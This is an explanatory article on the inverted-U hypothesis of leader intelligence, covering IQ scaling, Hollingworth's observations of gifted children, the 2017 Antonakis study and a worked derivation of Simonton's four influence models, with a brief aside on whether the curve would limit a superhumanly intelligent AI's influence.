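# Leader Intelligence and Perceived Effectiveness: The Inverted-U Hypothesis and Its Extension to AI

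## The hypothesis and how it is measured

According to the inverted-U hypothesis of leader intelligence, people rate a leader more highly as the leader's intelligence rises above the group's average, but only up to a point, after which ratings fall. The usual explanation is that followers stop understanding someone far more intelligent than they are. For example, if a committee's members average an IQ of 100 and the candidates for chair have IQs of 100, 120 and 150, the members would prefer the candidate with 120, who is quick enough to solve the committee's problems and still easy to follow. The candidate with 150 may have better solutions but get less credit for them. The hypothesis alone doesn't specify how steeply ratings fall, so this candidate could be rated above or below the one with 100.

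The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned the idea into a mathematical theory in 1985. The first direct test came three decades later. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared managers' scores on an intelligence test with their colleagues' ratings of them. The paper gives three reasons why very intelligent leaders might get low ratings: their solutions are harder to understand, their speech is more elaborate, and they can come across as cerebral and detached, and so as less typical of the group. Followers can understand everything a leader says and still feel that the leader is detached and not one of them.

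### IQ as a position in a distribution

A modern IQ score is based on a person's rank among other test takers. Test publishers give the test to a large sample, put the results in order and fit them to a bell curve (the normal distribution) with an average of 100. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around that average, and most current tests set it at 15 points. About two people in three score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. About one person in eleven scores 120 or higher (at least 1.33 SDs above the average), and only about one in 2,300 scores 150 or higher (at least 3.33 SDs above).

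An IQ of 150 indicates a rarer performance than an IQ of 100, not 50% more intelligence. How rare depends on the test's standard deviation (SD). With an SD of 16, which some older tests used and Simonton assumed in 1985, about one person in 1,100 scores 150 or more. It is therefore safer to express the gap between a leader and a group in SDs than in points.

Psychologists originally calculated IQ differently. They estimated a child's mental age, the age at which typical children perform as this child does, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old has a "ratio IQ" of 150. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin for users of the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet test, explains why publishers stopped using ratio IQs. Mental growth comes in spurts and plateaus, so the same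 ratio can mean different things at different ages. Mental age also works poorly for adults, because some abilities peak in early or middle adulthood while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing.

Ratio scores are much higher than modern scores at the top of the range. Ruf reprints a table that matches scores on Form L-M, the last Stanford-Binet edition to base its scores on the ratio, with scores on the 2003 edition. An old 100 corresponds to a new 96–100, but an old 130 corresponds to 114–121 and an old 145 to 122–133. Standard modern scores tend to stop between 150 and 160, so people who credit Einstein with an IQ near 200 are presumably repeating an estimate of a ratio IQ.

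This affects where the peak lies, because the oldest observations behind the hypothesis are of children tested when IQ was calculated as a ratio. A reader who takes an old score of 145 for a modern one will think the child's ability was far rarer than it was. The direction of this error is clear enough, but the exact conversion holds only for Form L-M, and earlier tests would need their own tables.

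### Who leads, how people rate them, and what they achieve

Writers on leadership often conflate three outcomes. Leader emergence refers to who comes to be seen or chosen as leader. Perceived effectiveness is how well followers, peers, superiors or voters judge that person to lead. Objective effectiveness is what the leader achieves on a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the leader, such as sales or output.

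The 2017 test measured perceived effectiveness, and Antonakis and colleagues state that a leader who is rated lower for being too intelligent may still be effective by an objective measure. Suppose the head of a firm picks the right market to enter, for reasons the staff never understand. The staff give poor ratings, and profits rise anyway. However, if the plan depends on the staff carrying out instructions they have misunderstood, the same gap in understanding will reduce profits too.

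Emergence can differ from both. A group may pass over a very intelligent candidate who would have led it well, or it may choose a fluent and likeable one who leads it badly. *A Theoretical Integration of Leader Emergence and Leadership Effectiveness*, a 2023 review article, calls these mismatches under-emergence and over-emergence. They complicate research that studies only sitting leaders. If groups tend to reject very intelligent candidates, the few who are chosen are probably unusual in other ways, perhaps in how plainly they speak. Their ratings could then be good even though very intelligent candidates had been penalised at the selection stage. The reverse can happen in an organisation that appoints its managers by examination, where high scorers get the job and meet the penalty only afterwards.

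The psychologist Cecil Gibb, quoted by Antonakis and colleagues, distinguished approval from results in 1969. He thought that more intelligence means wiser government, but that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by ..." Historians' ratings of past rulers don't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes. They are opinions, but they come from experts who know how things turned out and never had to follow the ruler's orders, so a penalty that followers impose for high intelligence could easily be missing from them.

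### A curve that flattens and a curve that turns down

Under the inverted-U hypothesis, perceived effectiveness falls once a leader's intelligence passes a certain point. This is easy to confuse with two milder and better-known claims, neither of which includes a decline. The psychologist Arthur Jensen wrote in 1980 that a 30-point difference in IQ matters more between 70 and 100 than between 130 and 160. That is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further point helps less than the one before but still helps. Malcolm Gladwell claimed in his 2008 bestseller *Outliers* that IQ points beyond about 120 bring no measurable real-world advantage, which means the curve levels off.

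The difference matters to employers. If intelligence has diminishing returns, the most intelligent candidate is never a worse choice than the others, all else being equal. That candidate may get lower ratings than someone with an IQ 20 points lower if the relationship is an inverted U.

Researchers usually look for the downturn with a regression, a method for finding the line or curve that best predicts one quantity from another. Let x be the leader's intelligence, in SDs above the group's average. A straight-line regression predicts the rating as a + b·x, where b is the slope. To allow the line to bend, the researcher adds the square of x:

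rating = a + b·x + c·x²

If c is negative, the squared term lowers the predicted rating by an amount that grows quickly as x increases. The slope is b + 2c·x, which equals zero at the peak, x = −b/(2c).

If b is 0.6 and c is −0.25, the peak is at 0.6/0.5, or 1.2 SDs above the mean, which is an IQ of 118 in a group that averages 100. Simonton's theory has its peak at about the same distance. With these values, and leaving out a because it is the same for everybody, the committee chair with an IQ of 100 scores 0, the one with 120 scores 0.36, and the one with 150 scores −0.78.

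These numbers are invented, and the last one should arouse suspicion. A parabola is symmetrical, so it must fall after the peak exactly as it rose before it, even if real followers' ratings do not. So few people score 150 or above that there will seldom be enough data in that range to correct the curve.

An inverted U requires more than a negative c. The peak must fall well inside the range of observed scores, and the slope beyond it must be reliably negative. A parabola fitted to a relationship that only flattens will also have a negative c, but its peak will often be near or beyond the highest scores in the sample.

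Random error in the tests makes a real curve harder to detect. Antonakis and colleagues took the reliability of their intelligence test to be .85, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The squared score is less reliable, at .85 × .85, or about .72. A sample large enough to detect a straight-line relationship may therefore be too small to detect a curve of similar strength, and studies that reported no curve may have had too little data to detect one.

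### The straight-line baseline

Most research on the subject has fitted straight lines to the data. The standard summary, *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), is a meta-analysis that pools results from 151 independent samples. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was .21, or .27 after correction for range restriction. The correction is needed because employers and voters have often screened out low scorers before researchers study leaders, and a narrow spread of scores makes a correlation look smaller than it would be among people in general.

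The .27 correlation covers both tested intelligence and intelligence as judged by other people. Judged intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership, unsurprisingly, because people who admire a leader tend to think the leader is intelligent. The inverted-U hypothesis concerns tested intelligence and perceived effectiveness, and the corrected correlation between them, which Antonakis and colleagues cite, is only .17. If the relationship is linear, a leader one SD more intelligent than another would be rated, on average, about a sixth of an SD higher, and intelligence would account for about 3% of the variation in ratings (.17 squared).

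Judge and colleagues found that intelligence correlated equally well with perceptual measures of leadership and with objective measures of what leaders achieve. This fits the hypothesis somewhat poorly, because if followers penalise very intelligent leaders who nonetheless get results, intelligence should correlate less with ratings than with results. The finding is not decisive, because two relationships can have the same linear correlation even when only one of them is curved.

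Corrected correlations also deserve some caution. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at .51. Sackett and colleagues reassessed twentieth-century data in 2022 and lowered the estimate to .31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reported .22 using data from this century. The leadership figures date from 2004 and could be too high in the same way.

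A weak correlation may mean that intelligence matters little to how people rate their leaders, but it can also come from a strong curved relationship. For example, five managers with IQs of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 might be rated 3.0, 3.8, 4.1, 3.8 and 3.0 out of 5 by their colleagues. The ratings follow IQ perfectly along a curve, but the best straight line through them is flat and the correlation is zero. Without the manager whose IQ is 140, the correlation is .74. The correlation therefore depends on which part of the curve the sampled leaders fall on, and a meta-analysis that pools samples from different parts can easily find a small positive correlation.

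The 2017 data show a similar pattern. After Antonakis and colleagues controlled for personality, age and gender, a linear term for intelligence explained on average an additional .0054 of the variation in ratings, or about half of one per cent. Adding the squared term explained a further .0343, roughly six times as much. This is only one sample of 171 managers, so the samples behind the 2004 figures may not contain the same curve, or any curve at all.

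The shape of this curve matters for artificial intelligence because a common argument holds that superhuman intelligence would lead to superhuman power, partly through influence over people. If high intelligence reduces a human leader's influence, and the same is true of machines, a system far more intelligent than its audience might persuade fewer people than a moderately intelligent one. If the curve only flattens, the more intelligent system would have no such disadvantage. And if high intelligence lowers only a leader's ratings, an unpopular system could still get results in any way that doesn't depend on approval. The hypothesis is also hard to apply to AI because IQ ranks people against other people, so a system that outperforms everyone has no position in the distribution. A peak defined in standard deviations above the group's average can't be applied to such a system until someone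 finds another way to measure the gap between it and the group.

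## Early observations of children, students and managers

The oldest observations behind the hypothesis come from New York schools in the 1920s, where the psychologist Leta Hollingworth studied children with very high IQs. In *Gifted Children*, Hollingworth (1926) wrote that a child who leads others is likely to be more intelligent than the group's average, "but not too much more intelligent." She meant popular leadership, in which children choose one of their number, by vote or informally, to organise a shared activity. Her observation therefore concerns leader emergence, and she reports nothing systematic on how well the chosen children led.

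In a group with an average IQ of 100, she expected the leader to score between 115 and 130, provided that the child was also about the same age as the rest, fairly large, good-looking, brave, generous and strong. Above 130 the chances of leading seemed to fall, and beyond 160 a child had very little chance. These limits depended on the group's average, so a child with an IQ of 160 might well lead a group that averaged 130. She described this shifting peak almost sixty years before Simonton's theory.

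Her main illustration is a nine-year-old boy, J., with an IQ of 190. In an ordinary fifth-grade class he never held any office and took almost no part in the other children's play. After a mental examination he moved to a special class where the average IQ was 164. Before the school year ended, his new classmates elected him editor of the class paper, "because J. knows so much", and then classroom monitor, "because J. will make us behave". The next year they made him captain for contests against other classes. When one pupil suggested that a teacher who had given many spelling tests should pick the team for a spelling match, the others preferred to let J. choose.

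Some psychologists of the time proposed a separate "social intelligence" to explain why very intelligent people often fail to lead. Hollingworth thought this highly improbable, since J. would have had to have it in one classroom and lack it in the other. She instead attributed the difference to the distance between him and his classmates. He used words such as "reciprocal" and "capitulate" because they were exact, but the children in his old class did not know them and concluded only that he was odd. They were also uninterested in the topics he raised, and he did not care about tag. She added that very intelligent people do not seek to lead groups far below their own level. This complicates the case for the hypothesis, because a child who never tries to lead has not been held back by followers' judgement.

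Her later book, published in 1942 after her death, describes a six-year-old with an IQ of 187. He kept trying to turn games into complicated patterns with a distant goal, while his playmates wanted to toss a ball or run about shouting. They resented his efforts and did not know many of the words he used. He then approached children of about twelve, whose mental age was close to his own, but they turned him away as "a baby". A gap in understanding could explain why his playmates rejected him, but hardly why the older children did, since his size and age were reason enough for them.

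### The 30-point rule

According to a popular rule, nobody can lead people whose IQs are more than 30 points below their own. The rule goes back to Hollingworth's paper on selecting and training leaders, reprinted in chapter 21 of the 1942 book. She wrote that a leadership pattern "will not form—or it will break up" when the gap between leader and led exceeds about 30 points.

The number fits what she had written in 1926. A leader with an IQ of 130 in a group averaging 100 is 30 points above it, and so is one with 160 in a group averaging 130. J. was 26 points above the class that elected him and perhaps 90 above the one that ignored him. But in 1926 she described chances that fall gradually from 130 to 160, not the breaking point of the later text. She offers no new data for the change. She cites "observation of children" but doesn't count the groups or compare leaders who were 20, 30 and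 40 points ahead.

She did allow rare exceptions, such as an eleven-year-old with an IQ close to 180 who ran for class president in a senior high school, where his classmates were around sixteen. When a supporter of his rival objected to having a president in knee pants, the boy gestured at a portrait of George Washington and reminded the voters that George was wearing knee pants when he became the father of the country. He won by a large majority, which she attributed to his audacity, good humour, presence of mind and real wish to be popular.

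The boy looks less exceptional when his ratio IQ is converted to a mental age. An eleven-year-old with an IQ of 180 has a mental age of just under 20, and a sixteen-year-old of average ability has a mental age of 16. He was therefore ahead of such classmates by about a quarter, the same lead that a child with an IQ of 124 has over average children of the same age. An IQ of 124 is within the range of 115 to 130 where she expected to find leaders. The case may fit her general idea quite well, but it also shows that a gap in IQ points is a poor measure of the difference between children of different ages.

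Another case is harder to reconcile with the rule. Hollingworth knew of a child with an IQ above 180 whom teachers described as an organiser of other children, although the group's average was 125, at least 55 points lower. She noted that several children in the group tested above 140 and that the child had the physique and temperament of a leader. Investigators had also reported that children above 140 led as often as those between 120 and 140. Hollingworth explained this by suggesting that children above 140 mostly attend private schools or schools in good districts, where the average is well above 100. This is plausible, but nobody had measured the groups in question to check it.

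The 1942 book also describes an "optimum intelligence", which is easily confused with the 30-point rule. She placed it between about 125 and 155, and a page or so later between 130 and 150, as the range most favourable to personal happiness and adjustment to society. She also linked it to leadership, because children in this range are far enough above average to win the confidence of others. They are also numerous enough to find friends like themselves, whereas children of 170 and above are "too intelligent to be understood" by most people they meet. The two ideas conflict for a child with an IQ of 150, who is within the optimum range but 50 points above an average class. Here too, selective schools and neighbourhoods have to close the gap.

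### How much the children's cases can support

J. is the most persuasive case because the same boy did badly in one group and well in another. But the move changed more than the average IQ of his classmates. He also got a new teacher, a new kind of lessons, a class that valued spelling matches, and a chance to start again among children who had never seen him left out. J. had drawn attention because he was isolated. Highly intelligent children who got on well in ordinary classes were less likely to come to a psychologist's notice, so the cases probably overstate how often such children failed to lead.

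The sample is also small, since the 1942 book describes only twelve children with IQs above 180. In an earlier paper that it reprints, Hollingworth wrote that five of the six such children she then knew had conspicuous difficulty in play, and that the sixth went to a private school where a number of pupils tested above 140. She also cites Lewis Terman, who ran a large study of gifted children in California. He found that children above 170 were generally more solitary in work and play than those around 140. His result rests on more than anecdote, but it concerns solitude, and other children might still be willing to follow a solitary child.

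A more serious problem is that schools often moved very intelligent children up a grade or more, so they were usually the youngest and among the smallest in the class. Hollingworth recognised this and remarked that boys in long trousers do not like to follow a boy in short ones. Her observations do not compare children of the same age and build who differed only in IQ, so they cannot separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of age and size.

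A gap of 30 IQ points also means different things at different ages in childhood. A six-year-old with an IQ of 130 is not quite two years ahead of average children in mental age, while a twelve-year-old with the same IQ is more than three and a half years ahead. The gap would also be smaller in modern scores. In the conversion table for Form L-M of the Stanford-Binet, the 30 points between old scores of 100 and 130 become only about 20 on the 2003 edition. Hollingworth's children took an edition earlier than Form L-M, so this figure is only a rough guide, but people who apply her 30 points to modern adult scores are very likely using the wrong number.

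Hollingworth's observations don't test the shape of the curve either. She did not report how many children at each IQ level became leaders, and finding a peak followed by a decline would require at least those counts. She acknowledged that these phenomena "have been little studied".

She also expected the trouble to be worst between the ages of four and nine and to lessen after that. She argued that a six-year-old among nine-year-olds is out of place physically and socially, but a sixteen-year-old among nineteen-year-olds is not. Adults can also look for company at their own level, for instance in learned societies. The isolation she saw in children is therefore weak evidence about adult leaders. Her argument doesn't prove that a very intelligent adult would do well in charge of an average group, though, since part of her point was that such adults can avoid average groups.

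Results from a personality inventory that she and a colleague gave in 1933 suggest the same. They tested 36 boys and 19 girls, aged eighteen and a half on average, whose childhood IQs had ranged from 135 to 190. The boys averaged 87 for dominance, compared with 46 for male college students in general. The girls' lead over other students in dominance was small enough to be due to chance. Both sexes described themselves as much more self-sufficient than other students. If years of rejection had taught these young people to hold back, one would expect lower dominance scores, but a questionnaire cannot show whether anyone followed their lead.

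### From schoolchildren to adults

Later writers often left out that the early research was on children. The book *Multiple Intelligences and Leadership* cites the 1926 work as a general finding that followers do not identify with a leader who is too much more intelligent than they are. Tallinn University's course page *Intelligence* similarly advises that managers' ability should not differ too much from that of their subordinates. In a discussion on Slashdot's *why people dislike really smart leaders* (2018), a reader called it a "simple fact" that people don't accept leaders whose IQ is more than about 20 points above their own, and said this holds for IQs from about 70 to 160. The reader cited no study and gave examples with gaps of 30 points.

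Reviews of research on both adults and children would be a better foundation, and the best known is Ralph Stogdill's from 1948. According to Tallinn University's *Research on Leadership Traits*, it covered more than 124 studies from 1904 to 1947 and found that leaders differed from other group members in intelligence and in traits such as alertness, initiative and self-confidence. *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership* (Zaccaro, 2007) adds that in Stogdill's review, the average member's intelligence limited how much influence a leader's own intelligence had. That agrees with J.'s story. However, these studies dealt with traits of every kind, and we can't tell from the total how many compared leaders slightly ahead of their groups with leaders far ahead.

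Richard Mann's 1959 review is the usual source for the simpler view that leaders are more intelligent, with no upper limit. According to Tallinn University's *Leadership Attributes*, Mann examined more than 1,400 findings on personality and leadership in small groups and found that leaders were strong in intelligence, among other traits. A 1986 meta-analysis of his material by Robert Lord and colleagues again found a significant relationship between intelligence and how people perceive leaders.

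Mann's result and Hollingworth's can both be true, since leaders who are only moderately ahead of their groups are still more intelligent than their followers on average. Small groups also seldom include anyone who is far ahead. About 2.3% of people have an IQ above 130 on a modern test, so only about 11% of randomly formed groups of five would include anyone in that range, where the decline should appear. Mann's evidence therefore supports the rising part of the curve and has little bearing on the rest.

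Both reviews examined who comes to be seen as a leader in groups without a formal one. In 1963, the industrial psychologist Edwin Ghiselli published a study of people who already held the job. Zaccaro cites it for a curved relationship between intelligence and performance, in which leaders with very high or very low intelligence were less effective than those in between. This is the early result closest to the hypothesis. How strongly it supports the hypothesis depends on how many people scored at the top, how far their performance fell and who judged it, but Zaccaro's one-sentence summary gives none of these details. It also doesn't compare the leaders' scores with those of their subordinates. A decline among the highest scorers would fit the idea that followers couldn't understand them, but it could also have other explanations, such as boredom with the work.

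In a second paper, *The Validity of Management Traits in Relation to Occupational Level*, Ghiselli (1963) found a different pattern. He measured intelligence, supervisory ability, initiative, self-assurance and perceived occupational level in eleven groups whose jobs ranged from line positions to upper management, and scores rose with the level of the job. Companies evidently did not keep high scorers out of senior posts. This is compatible with performance falling at the highest scores, because average scores can rise from one level to the next while the highest scorers within each level do worse than their colleagues. It would also fit the idea that the best score depends on the group being led, if senior managers lead more intelligent subordinates.

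There is a little evidence that more intelligent managers may be more easily bored. *Effect of Organization Size on Validity of Intelligence Score as a Predictor* followed 428 men who had taken an intelligence test before receiving their business degrees from Stanford, grouped them by the size of their employers, and compared their scores with several measures of success as executives. Higher scorers were less interested in their jobs, with a correlation of −0.30, and no other correlation was significant. The paper rightly warns against generalising from this, since one significant result among several can easily be due to chance. The lack of any other relationship is also hard to interpret. It could be due to the narrow range of scores among graduates of a selective business school, to a curve that peaks in the middle of that range, or to intelligence making no difference.

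By the end of the 1960s, there were suggestive cases of children and at least one report of a downturn among adults. Cecil Gibb's 1969 remark that "the evidence suggests" the crowd prefers to be ill-governed sounds like a summary of much more. Antonakis and colleagues, who quote the remark and call it cynical, identify no particular study behind it.

Hollingworth's classrooms offer some support for his claim about what the crowd prefers, at least among nine-year-olds, but none for his claim that "every increment of intelligence means wiser government", because she did not measure whether groups with more intelligent leaders did better. She had raised the same concern in 1926, when she wrote that democratic theory assumes a group will choose the best intelligence to lead it, and that where this fails the group suffers errors and miseries that a more intelligent leader could have avoided, provided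 that the leader was also humane. Ghiselli's curve is hard to reconcile with either writer's view. If the most intelligent leaders actually performed worse, and were not just rated worse by the people under them, then some increments of intelligence did not make for better government.

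## Simonton's four models of intelligence and influence

Hollingworth gave a number for how far a leader can be ahead of a group, but no theory to derive it. Simonton offered one in his 1985 paper *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups*. He started from the bell curve of intelligence, added assumptions about who accepts influence from whom, and calculated the IQ at which a person should have the most influence. The paper contains no new data, and Simonton lists it under "Theoretical Analyses" in *Representative Journal Articles*.

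Simonton's theory consists of four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. *The leadership IQ dilemma*, a plain-language summary from the University of Lausanne, lists the four ingredients as intellectual superiority, comprehension, criticism and intellectual stratification. In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton describes the outcome as a person's influence over other group members. This is closer to leader emergence than to ratings of existing leaders, although Antonakis and colleagues later applied the models to ratings as well.

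To write the models down, let z be the number of standard deviations by which a person's intelligence exceeds the group's average. Simonton uses a standard deviation of 16 IQ points, so z = 1 means an IQ of 116 in a group that averages 100. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

### Superiority: a curve that only rises

The superiority model (Model 1) assumes that group members want problems solved and accept influence from anyone who is better at solving them than they are. A person's influence is then the share of the group that he or she outranks:

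influence = Φ(z)

Someone with an IQ of 100 outranks half the group. Moving up to 116 adds 34 percentage points, the next 16 points of IQ add about 14, and the 16 after that add only 2. Simonton concluded that intelligence has a negligible connection with influence beyond an IQ of about 120. "Negligible" is a little strong, since about 11% of the group still ranks above a person at 120, but that is far less than the 79 percentage points gained by going from 80 to 120.

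The curve flattens because few people are left to outrank, regardless of whether extra intelligence is still useful. Someone with an IQ of 164 may solve problems that someone with an IQ of 148 can't, but the model gives them practically the same influence because both outrank nearly everybody. The difference would presumably matter to a group whose survival depended on solving one very hard problem.

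### Comprehension: the first downturn

The comprehension model (Model 2) drops the assumption that everyone can follow what the leader says. Simonton set the comprehension limit, the largest gap across which a listener can still follow a speaker, at about 1 SD. Only people who are less intelligent than the leader, but by no more than 1 SD, now count as followers:

influence = Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)

A person with an IQ of 116 outranks 84% of the group, but the 50% who score below 100 can't follow, which leaves 34% as potential followers. A person with an IQ of 100 also has 34%, the half he or she outranks minus the 16% who score below 84. The best position is between the two. As a leader's IQ rises, he or she gains the people just overtaken and loses those at the bottom of the comprehension range. Gains and losses balance when the bell curve is equally high at both ends of the range, which happens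 when the ends are equally far from the average. That puts the leader at z = 0.5, an IQ of 108, with followers from 92 to 108. They make up 38.3% of the group, the most any 16-point range can contain.

Because the comprehension model is symmetric, it predicts the same influence for a person with an IQ of 132 as for one with an IQ of 84. Each has about 14% of the group within the 16 points below. This seems implausible for a committee or a club. Antonakis and colleagues consider the model most useful where a group's social and emotional needs matter and its tasks don't. A group of friends choosing who should keep the peace might care little about problem-solving, but even there the model seems to overestimate the influence of the person with an IQ of 84.

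### Criticism: the peak moves up

The missing element is what more intelligent members do to a leader. In the comprehension model they are simply not influenced. In the criticism model (Model 3) they can also challenge the leader and appear more competent, so Simonton subtracted their share of the group:

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share who are less intelligent and able to follow, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. The expression simplifies to 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1. Each person the leader overtakes now counts twice, once for no longer being a critic and once for becoming a follower, while each person who drops out of the comprehension range counts once. The peak is therefore where the bell curve is twice as high at the bottom of the range as at the leader's own position. The height of the bell curve is proportional to e^(−z²/2),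 so taking logarithms gives

ln 2 − z²/2 = −(z − 1)²/2

and solving for z gives z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.19. In IQ points this is 119, the figure in Simonton's abstract.

The following values are calculations from the formula for a group that averages 100. They don't describe anyone's measured influence.

| Leader's position (z) | IQ | Less intelligent and able to follow | More intelligent | Influence |
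|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 119 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 132 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 148 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| very large | – | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |

The leader at the peak has fewer followers than the one with an IQ of 108, but far fewer critics. The decline after the peak is gradual. A leader with an IQ of 132 does about as well as one with an IQ of 110, and still much better than an average member.

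The downturn would be hard to see in small groups, which seldom include anyone far above average. The most intelligent of five randomly chosen people is on average 1.16 SDs above the population average, almost exactly at the peak. A group that followed Simonton's criticism model would therefore often pick the same person as a group that always chose its most intelligent member.

### What happens at very large gaps

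The last row of the table shows that as the leader's intelligence increases without limit, the shares of followers and critics both go to zero, because everyone becomes unable to follow and nobody is left who could criticise. The difference between the shares therefore also goes to zero. The curve is negative for anyone with an IQ below about 105, but it never falls below zero past its peak. A leader too intelligent for anyone to understand therefore scores higher than an average member of the group, who has 34% of the group as followers and 50% as critics.

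On Simonton's scale, the committee's three candidates, with IQs of 100, 120 and 150, score −0.16, 0.19 and 0.02 respectively. The candidate with an IQ of 150 comes second, whereas the parabola with invented values put that candidate far behind the one with an IQ of 100. Researchers who test the theory by adding a squared term to a regression are fitting a curve that falls ever faster after its peak, but the theory's curve levels off. The two curves are similar near the peak and very different 3 or 4 standard deviations above the average.

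The score of zero at very large gaps depends on an assumption that the theory takes for granted: people who can't understand a leader neither follow nor resist. But Antonakis and colleagues write that a large gap also makes the leader less typical of the group, which sounds more like a reason for rejection than for indifference. If each member who can't understand the leader counts against them as heavily as a critic does, the peak moves back to 108, and the score at very large gaps falls to −1, far below the average member's −0.32. The incomprehensible leader does worse than the average member even if each baffled member counts for only slightly more than about a fifth of a critic.

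Popular accounts tend to err in the opposite direction. *The Inappropriately Excluded* (Ferguson, 2015), an essay on the careers of people with very high IQs, states that Simonton "found" persuasiveness to be greatest when speaker and audience are about 20 points apart. Simonton derived that number from assumptions, not observations. The essay then adds Hollingworth's 30-point limit and concludes that speakers who exceed it confuse their audiences and lose their jobs in broadcasting or fail to win elections. The criticism model has no cutoff at 30 points. Influence there is 0.13, about two-thirds of the maximum, because the comprehension limit applies between two individuals, not between the leader and the group's average. About 16% of the group can still understand a leader 30 points above the average.

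### Groups with different averages

The models so far assume that the group is a cross-section of the population, but most real groups are not. Antonakis and colleagues contrast juvenile gangs with national parliaments. The stratification model (Model 4) keeps the reasoning about comprehension and criticism but measures the leader's position from the group's own average. If the group averages 110, the peak moves to about 129. EHS Today, a trade magazine, gives 128 for the same group, presumably because 1.2 SDs is 18 points on a test with an SD of 15 and about 19 points on one with an SD of 16.

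Like Hollingworth's, this peak moves with the group, but Simonton calculated the gap between the peak and the group's mean. In his abstract, he puts it at 8 to 20 points, depending on the version of the model. The lower end is the half SD of the comprehension model, and the upper end is close to the 19 points of the criticism model. His range only partly overlaps with Hollingworth's 15 to 30 points, which were in ratio IQs.

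Simonton also predicted a high correlation between a group's average IQ and the IQ of its most influential member. Such a correlation would be weak evidence for his theory, because more intelligent groups would usually have more intelligent leaders even if they chose them by lot. A better test is whether the leader's IQ exceeds the group's average by about the predicted amount, and whether members who exceed it by more have less influence.

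The published figure of 129 also assumes that intelligence varies as much within the group as in the whole population. A group that has been through the same exams or hiring process is probably more uniform. Suppose its scores have a standard deviation of only 10 points, while people can still understand someone up to 16 points above them. The formula then puts the peak about 12 points above the group's average, at 122. In a more uniform group, a leader needs a smaller advantage in intelligence to avoid most critics, and a larger one only loses followers.

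### How much depends on the comprehension limit

Simonton's limit of 1 SD looks like the weakest number in the theory, because it is round and surprisingly strict. A leader at the peak of the criticism model would be too intelligent for about 58% of the group to understand. Taken literally, the limit means that a person with an IQ of 119 makes no sense to anyone below 103, which would make ordinary conversation in a shop or an office almost impossible. The limit is more plausible for judging complicated arguments, but leaders also say many simple things.

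The peak turns out to depend very little on it. Replace the limit of 1 SD with any limit d, and the same steps as before give

z = d/2 + (ln 2)/d

This generalisation is a calculation from the criticism model, as are the values here:

| Comprehension limit (SDs) | Peak (z) | Peak IQ | Influence at the peak | Unable to follow the leader at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.30 | 121 | 0.10 | 71% |
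| 1 | 1.19 | 119 | 0.19 | 58% |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 119 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 122 | 0.57 | 26% |

The peak is lowest, at 1.18 SDs, when the limit is also 1.18 SDs, and it stays between 1.18 and 1.35 SDs for every limit from 0.75 to 2 SDs. Even if people could follow anyone up to 30 points above them, the peak would move only from 119 to 121. The peak moves little because two effects nearly cancel. A wider limit lets the leader move up without losing followers, but it also gives the leader more followers to lose, so avoiding the last few critics becomes relatively less important.

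Real listeners surely differ in how large a gap they can cope with, but this does not change the result either. If each listener's limit is somewhere between 0.75 and 2 SDs and is unrelated to the listener's own intelligence, the combined curve must also peak between 1.18 and 1.35, because every curve that goes into it rises before that range and falls after it.

This stability makes the prediction robust, but it also makes the peak's location a poor guide to the comprehension limit. A peak 1.2 SDs above the group's average would fit limits of 1 SD and 1.5 SDs equally well. The decline after the peak is more informative. With a limit of 1 SD, a leader at z = 2 has about 41% less influence than the maximum, compared with about 20% less with a limit of 2 SDs. Measuring the decline would require many leaders with very high scores.

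If the limit is only half an SD, the peak rises to 1.64, an IQ of 126, because hardly anyone can follow any leader and a leader does best by having no critics. If the limit grows without bound, Φ(z − d) goes to zero and influence becomes 2Φ(z) − 1. This is the superiority curve on a different scale, and it never turns down, so the downturn in Simonton's theory comes entirely from people who cannot follow the leader.

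### Social groups and task groups

The peak depends much more on the weight given to criticism than on the comprehension limit. Simonton's subtraction gives one critic the same weight as one follower. If each critic counts w times as much, the peak with a comprehension limit of 1 SD is at z = 0.5 + ln(1 + w). With w = 0, the peak is at an IQ of 108, as in the comprehension model. It rises to 114 with w = 0.5, 119 with w = 1, and 130 with w = 3. Tripling the weight from 1 to 3 moves the peak by 11 points, while doubling the comprehension limit moves it by 2 or 3.

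The criticism model equals the superiority model plus the comprehension model, minus 1. Everyone in the group is either more or less intelligent than the leader, so subtracting the critics, who are more intelligent, is the same as adding those who are less intelligent and subtracting 1. This explains the remark by Antonakis and colleagues that a gap of about 1.2 SDs is best when a group gives equal weight to social-emotional goals and to its tasks. Superiority matters for solving the task and comprehension for keeping the group together, and the criticism model weights the two equally.

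A group that cares only about its social life should therefore prefer a leader about half an SD above its average. The more the task matters, the further above the group's average the best leader is, and if only the task matters, the curve rises without a peak. For example, the members of a walking club may want someone easy to talk to, while a team repairing a failed power station will tolerate a leader who is very hard to understand if no one else can find the fault. Antonakis and colleagues consider chief executives' work more task-oriented than middle managers', so they expect the peak for chief executives to be much higher, or perhaps not to exist.

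This flexibility makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. If a study finds a lower peak than expected, researchers can say that the leaders had mainly social duties, and if it finds no downturn, they can say that the work was mostly about tasks. These explanations may be correct, but they count as support only if somebody measures the balance between social and task goals before looking at the ratings. Neither the formulas nor the published descriptions include a way to measure it.

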